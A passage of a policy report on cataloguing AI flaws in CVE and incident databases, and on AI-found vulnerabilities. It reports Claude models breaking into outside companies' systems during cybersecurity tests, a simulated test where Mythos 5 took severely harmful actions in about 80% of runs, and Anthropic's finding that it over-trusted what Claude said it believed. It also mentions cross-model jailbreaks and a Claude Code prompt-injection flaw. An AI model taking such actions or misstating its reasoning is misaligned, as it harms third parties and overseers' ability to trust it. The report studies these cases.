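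ATLAS also fits poorly, because it describes attacks on AI systems, and in this case the AI system was attacking ordinary computers. Some of its techniques for agents might help describe individual steps, but a case study would have to treat the model as both the attacker and the malfunctioning product.

The AI Incident Database records these events. Its *Claude* page lists the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, and the fourth has a separate entry. *Incident 1627* (2026) covers the Opus 4.7 case and collects 16 reports about it, including Anthropic's own. Anthropic had not said exactly when the incident happened, so the editor used the date of disclosure and explained why in a note.

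An incident entry is less suited to recording how a model tends to behave. Anthropic simulated a misconfigured test and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Those figures could form the core of a flaw entry, which AVID's broader taxonomy could accommodate. The best arrangement would be an incident entry for each break-in, linked to a flaw entry for the behaviour they shared.

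### Proposals to widen or connect reporting

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard report for flaws that outside researchers find in general-purpose AI systems. The researcher would record the system and version, how to reproduce the behaviour, which policy it violates, and how severe and common it seems to be. Reports about real-world events or malicious attackers would include further details.

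The paper gives two reasons for covering more than security. First, many of the failures outsiders find concern safety, discrimination or privacy, which security bug-bounty programmes often exclude. Second, the same flaw may affect several companies, since a jailbreak written for one model frequently works on others. A researcher who reports it to one developer has no simple way to warn the rest, so the paper recommends a central body to pass reports to everyone affected.

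Longpre and colleagues also want developers to run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and to give researchers a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue them or suspend their accounts for testing in good faith. The form would have limited value without that protection. A broad scope also adds to the work of security teams, which already have to sort through weak reports. Complaints about bias or harmful advice can take longer to assess because people disagree about what the model should have done.

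US Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure AI Act in May 2024. It would have required NIST to update the NVD to cover AI security vulnerabilities, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to update the CVE programme or develop a new process for them. It would have kept voluntary reports of AI security and safety incidents in a separate public database rather than in CVE. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when that Congress ended.

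CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* the same month. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI-related vulnerabilities and incidents with the government and one another, and includes checklists of what to send. It gives a company dealing with an attack somewhere to report it, but does not create a public catalogue.

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) but set no opening date. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the National Cyber Director. Members of similar centres in industries such as banking exchange warnings about current threats. Even a successful AI-ISAC would add little to the public record, because members share sensitive information on the understanding that it stays within the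 group. It would also focus on security threats, leaving out most of the bias and reliability problems that AVID accepts.

### The cost of separate lists

The main objection to having several catalogues is that they fragment the record and go out of date. The AI Incident Database, for example, gives the four Claude incidents four numbers. The incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, combines the breaches of three organisations in a single entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Anthropic counts seven test runs, because four runs of the same test attacked the same company. A researcher could therefore reasonably count one, four or seven incidents.

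The explanations differ too. The OECD entry, dated 1 September, has an AI-generated summary that attributes the breaches to misconfigured test environments. That was close to Anthropic's original account, but on 9 September Anthropic concluded that the models' behaviour was also at fault and that it had earlier put too much trust in what Claude said it believed. The AI Incident Database then attached an abridged copy of the new report to all four entries. Every catalogue that covers an event needs this kind of update each time the account changes.

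AVID's Proofpoint entry has not changed since it was published in 2023. That may be harmless for an attack from 2019, but an entry on a current model could mislead people within months if nobody records that the developer has replaced the model.

Defenders of separate lists can reply that most of this material falls outside CVE's scope, so closing AVID and the AI Incident Database would leave biased models and harmful accidents without a public record. CVE has maintenance problems too, as the empty product fields in the Proofpoint record show. Separate catalogues also do less harm when they share an identifier, as they do for the Proofpoint attack. The Claude incidents have no shared identifier, so a reader must compare names, dates and descriptions to work out that the OECD's single entry and several AI Incident Database entries cover the same events.

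## How many AI flaws reach CVE, and can the system handle them?

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, classified about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 and found that roughly 2,000 (1.57%) concerned AI. About 1,340 of these (1.05% of all records) were ordinary software flaws in the AI supply chain, which consists of the libraries, file formats and tools that people use to build and run models. The PyTorch file-loading flaw is of this kind. The other 670 or so (0.52%) involved adversarial AI, meaning attacks on how a model learns or responds.

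Maugeri built a system of language-model agents to classify each record as non-AI, AI supply chain or adversarial AI. The system used an "actor-critic" pattern, in which one agent proposes an answer and another criticises it. It then matched the adversarial records to NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Records with adversarial implications became more common from 2024, but some of the taxonomy's categories still had few records.

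The smallest category is the most sensitive to mistakes. If the agents had wrongly labelled one in every 1,000 non-AI records as adversarial, about 126 of the 670 would be false. They could also have missed cases, because a short CVE description may not mention that a model was involved. The results are therefore best read as a rough guide to scale, and Maugeri recommends that future work draw on suppliers' full advisories and use more advanced language models.

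An attack can be common and still have few CVE records. CNAs may consider it out of scope, as NVIDIA does for most flaws in models, or finders may publish a paper without asking for an identifier. Some finders may also have nowhere to report a flaw. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors, found that only 64% had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities and 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. Model providers were the most likely to mention them, while many companies that build applications on models had generic policies. This is worrying if most of the problems arise in applications, as the CVE AI Working Group believes.

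### Why the counts disagree

Comparing the one entry that Musser and colleagues knew of in September 2022 with Maugeri's 670 would greatly exaggerate the growth. Musser and colleagues were looking for flaws in models themselves, whereas Maugeri used a broader definition and searched nearly five years of records. That one entry, the Proofpoint flaw, would not appear in Maugeri's total because it entered the NVD in 2020.

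Security companies produce much higher numbers by defining AI more broadly. Black Kite's *The AI Factor* cites a Trend Micro count of more than 2,100 AI-related CVEs in 2025, or 4.42% of that year's records. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* places just over half of its AI-related CVEs under graphics processors and other AI hardware. Many are memory errors in NVIDIA drivers and similar software. An organisation running an AI data centre needs to know about them, but they are little help in judging the security of models.

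Expel, another security company, counted by supplier and found more than 1,250 CVEs across 50 AI vendors. It found evidence that about 50 of them (4.2%) had been exploited. No count for 2026 seems to use Maugeri's categories, so the current number of adversarial AI records is unknown.

### Flaws that AI finds in other software

Most of the pressure on CVE in 2026 came from flaws in conventional software, many of which AI probably helped to find. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review whose authors include NIST researchers, counted 89,749 CVE records published between January and October, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Of the 2026 records, 16,949 were published in October.

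The share of this increase that is due to AI is harder to determine. Lbath and colleagues found 2,290 records from the first ten months of 2026 that listed an AI system as the finder, up from 268 in 2025. These made up only 2.4% to 2.8% of the records in each quarter, but that is a minimum because most records do not name the tool used to find the flaw.

There is also indirect evidence. Lbath and colleagues found that suppliers published 2.8 times as many records about their own products as a year earlier. Between 2019 and 2025, the number had never grown by more than a factor of 1.3 in a year. Suppliers had access to their own code all along, so something must have made them better at searching it, or keener to do so. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, found that high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 large organisations in June were more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. It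 attributes part of the rise to AI making flaws easier to find, but says greater interest in looking for them may also have contributed.

Published CVE records cover only a fraction of the vulnerabilities AI has found. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had used its models to find and disclose 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects. It knew of 629 that maintainers had patched, and the disclosures had led to only 230 CVE records. Some findings had an identifier from GitHub's separate advisory system instead. If maintainers work through the rest, this one company's programme could produce thousands more CVE records.

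This surge also affects AI flaws. Automated searches will probably find more bugs in AI frameworks, as in other software, so the supply-chain count could rise even if the frameworks are no less secure than before. More importantly, the same people handle reports of conventional bugs and of AI-specific flaws. Deciding whether a prompt injection crosses a security boundary usually takes more judgement than confirming a buffer overflow, so a busy team has a reason to leave the prompt injection report until later.

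### What NIST's triage means for AI libraries

NIST's analysts added details to nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. Even at that pace, they would have covered less than half of the records published in the first ten months of 2026. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, said at a conference in April that "our ability to keep up is just not there," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

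NIST announced its new priorities on the same day. It also moved its whole backlog of records from before March 2026 into the "Not Scheduled" category, which it will revisit only as resources allow. The agency acknowledged that its criteria might miss some serious vulnerabilities, and invited users to email requests for particular records.

Most AI libraries plausibly fall outside the priorities, but the rules do not exclude them. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) lists identity systems, operating systems and web browsers among the categories of critical software, and AI libraries are not an obvious fit. A flaw in a library can still qualify if attackers are known to be exploiting it or if the federal government uses the library. A framework as common as PyTorch has a good chance of meeting the second test, but a new agent toolkit with a few hundred users probably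 does not. The priorities could therefore cover most installations of AI libraries but leave out most of the libraries.

Records outside NIST's priorities still appear in the NVD, but they may lack the product information that scanners use unless the CNA has supplied it. This matters most for supply-chain flaws, which customers can usually fix by upgrading. NIST's additions were already less useful for flaws in models, as the Proofpoint record showed.

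### Records of flaws that never existed

In July 2026, dozens of new CVEs appeared for SQLite, a widely used database engine, and two other projects, all from a single GitHub repository. The security company JFrog concluded that AI had invented 54 of the repository's 55 vulnerabilities, according to *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026).

JFrog's *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* explains that the advisories behind the SQLite records cited code that was missing from the listed versions or unrelated to the supposed bug. The sample attacks did not crash the program, and SQLite's own advisory page listed none of the flaws. JFrog also ran the advisories' text through an AI detector, which is weaker evidence than the missing code. Yet the NVD and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had both rated the flaws critical, and Red Hat had initially given one the maximum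 score of 10.0.

A post on the SQLite User Forum (2026) complained that MITRE seemed to accept CVE requests without checking them but demanded proof before removing a record. Outside researchers and SQLite's users checked the reports instead. MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on the day JFrog published its analysis, according to *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026).

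A false claim about a model would be harder to expose. Anyone with the source code can see that a function does not exist, but to refute a claim that a prompt makes a model leak data, a reviewer may need to run many trials on the right version, which the supplier may already have replaced. If CVE accepts more flaws in models, it will need to ask for better evidence than it received for SQLite.

### AI developers as numbering authorities

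CISA, which backs the CVE programme, wants AI companies to play a bigger part in it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). The programme had 502 CNAs by the end of March 2026, and Anthropic joined on 28 July. *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's scope includes software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI models, were already issuing CVE records.

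The programme has a separate pilot for AI companies that find flaws in other organisations' products. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets an initial period of six months, followed by a review. Participants must supply reproducible evidence and have a person validate each finding. They should also propose a fix where feasible, and must not assign an identifier if the attack depends on an unsupported or unrealistic installation. These requirements would have prevented most of the SQLite records.

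Participants must also leave a flaw to the supplier if the supplier is a CNA. Otherwise, they tell the supplier that it may choose any CNA to handle the record. They can assign the identifier and publish the record themselves after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so. They must still follow a coordinated disclosure process for medium- and high-severity flaws, so the 72 hours is not a deadline for producing a fix. But it is a short time for a volunteer maintainer to choose a CNA, especially if the maintainer has just received dozens of reports.

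The CVE Board clarified in August that the pilot does not change existing rules or anyone's scope. Its members also discussed duplicate findings, disclosure and who gets credit for AI-assisted discoveries, according to CVE Program minutes. They planned a small group to review these concerns and the scope of CNAs, and to recommend any changes.

None of this requires an AI developer to record flaws in its own models. As a CNA, Anthropic gets the first decision on whether a problem in Claude is a vulnerability. The records so far suggest that most entries will be application flaws. AKAOMA's *anthropic CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* (2026) listed 27 CVEs associated with the company by 12 May, before it became a CNA. Two of the company's records cover flaws in the software around a model. According to vuln.today, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, failed to check inputs from external tools,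 which let a malicious server inject commands (CVE-2026-25722). GCVE lists the other, CVE-2026-22561, as a flaw in the installer for Claude on Windows.

Two developments give reason to expect more openness over time. Suppliers have published many more records for their own software, which suggests that companies will disclose flaws in quantity when they find and fix them themselves. Anthropic also disclosed its models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests. But a developer can report a model's behaviour without accepting that it is a vulnerability, and admitting to a flaw in patched code is much easier than admitting to a weakness that may remain in a model's next version. A useful sign of greater openness would be a CVE record that names a model version as the affected product and describes a flaw in the model itself.

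### Overload, or a list doing its job?

The CVE Program held a virtual forum on AI-enabled discovery on 30 July 2026, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Participants described report volumes rising tenfold or more, along with backlogs, duplicates and widespread burnout. According to the CVE Program's published notes (2026), obviously bad AI reports were becoming less common, but weak reports now often looked professional and so took longer to reject.

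Some participants said AI also saved them work by helping them draft records, reproduce bugs and compare findings. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes under discussion needed no human changes, although people still reviewed them. For most respondents, these savings did not make up for the extra volume.

Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security, a company that analyses vulnerability data, argued in a talk titled "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled" that CVE exists to solve a naming problem, so a longer list does not mean that vulnerabilities have become unmanageable. More organisations now report flaws that might previously have gone unrecorded, and only a small share of published CVEs need urgent action. In his view, words such as "tsunami" lead managers and suppliers to respond unproductively. He would rather measure exploitation and repairs than the number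 of records.

The figures on exploitation and repairs partly support him. Lbath and colleagues found that, in a sample of 1,417 advisories from one disclosure programme, the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days each year from 2016 to 2026. The latest quarter was higher, at 148 days, but included only 28 fixed cases. Among flaws that attackers were known to exploit, the delay between publication and listing in the federal catalogue had not shortened. However, maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the reports sent to them in bulk. The median counts only completed fixes, so it can miss a growing backlog of unfixed flaws.

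The accounts of overload also have limits. Nearly half of the forum's survey participants worked on receiving and validating reports, where the pressure is greatest, and the organisers treated the survey as a trial run. A minority of participants had noticed no meaningful change. Ben Edwards, a colleague of Gamblin's, saw signs of recent growth in the CNAs' publication data but cautioned against drawing conclusions from anecdotes. He pointed out that people still have to review a finding before it becomes a CVE record, which slows the effect of faster discovery.

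Gamblin's argument about the length of the list is convincing, but a naming system also needs each name to refer to one real flaw, and volume has begun to interfere with that. The SQLite batch named flaws that did not exist. In August, the Board discussed a CNA that had combined several vulnerabilities into single records and had cited rising volume and efficiency as its reasons. CVE Program minutes record concern that this disrupts security tools, which rely on identifying each vulnerability separately. Board members generally agreed to reinforce the rule of one record per vulnerability, and planned to ask other CNAs how common the practice was and what was driving it.
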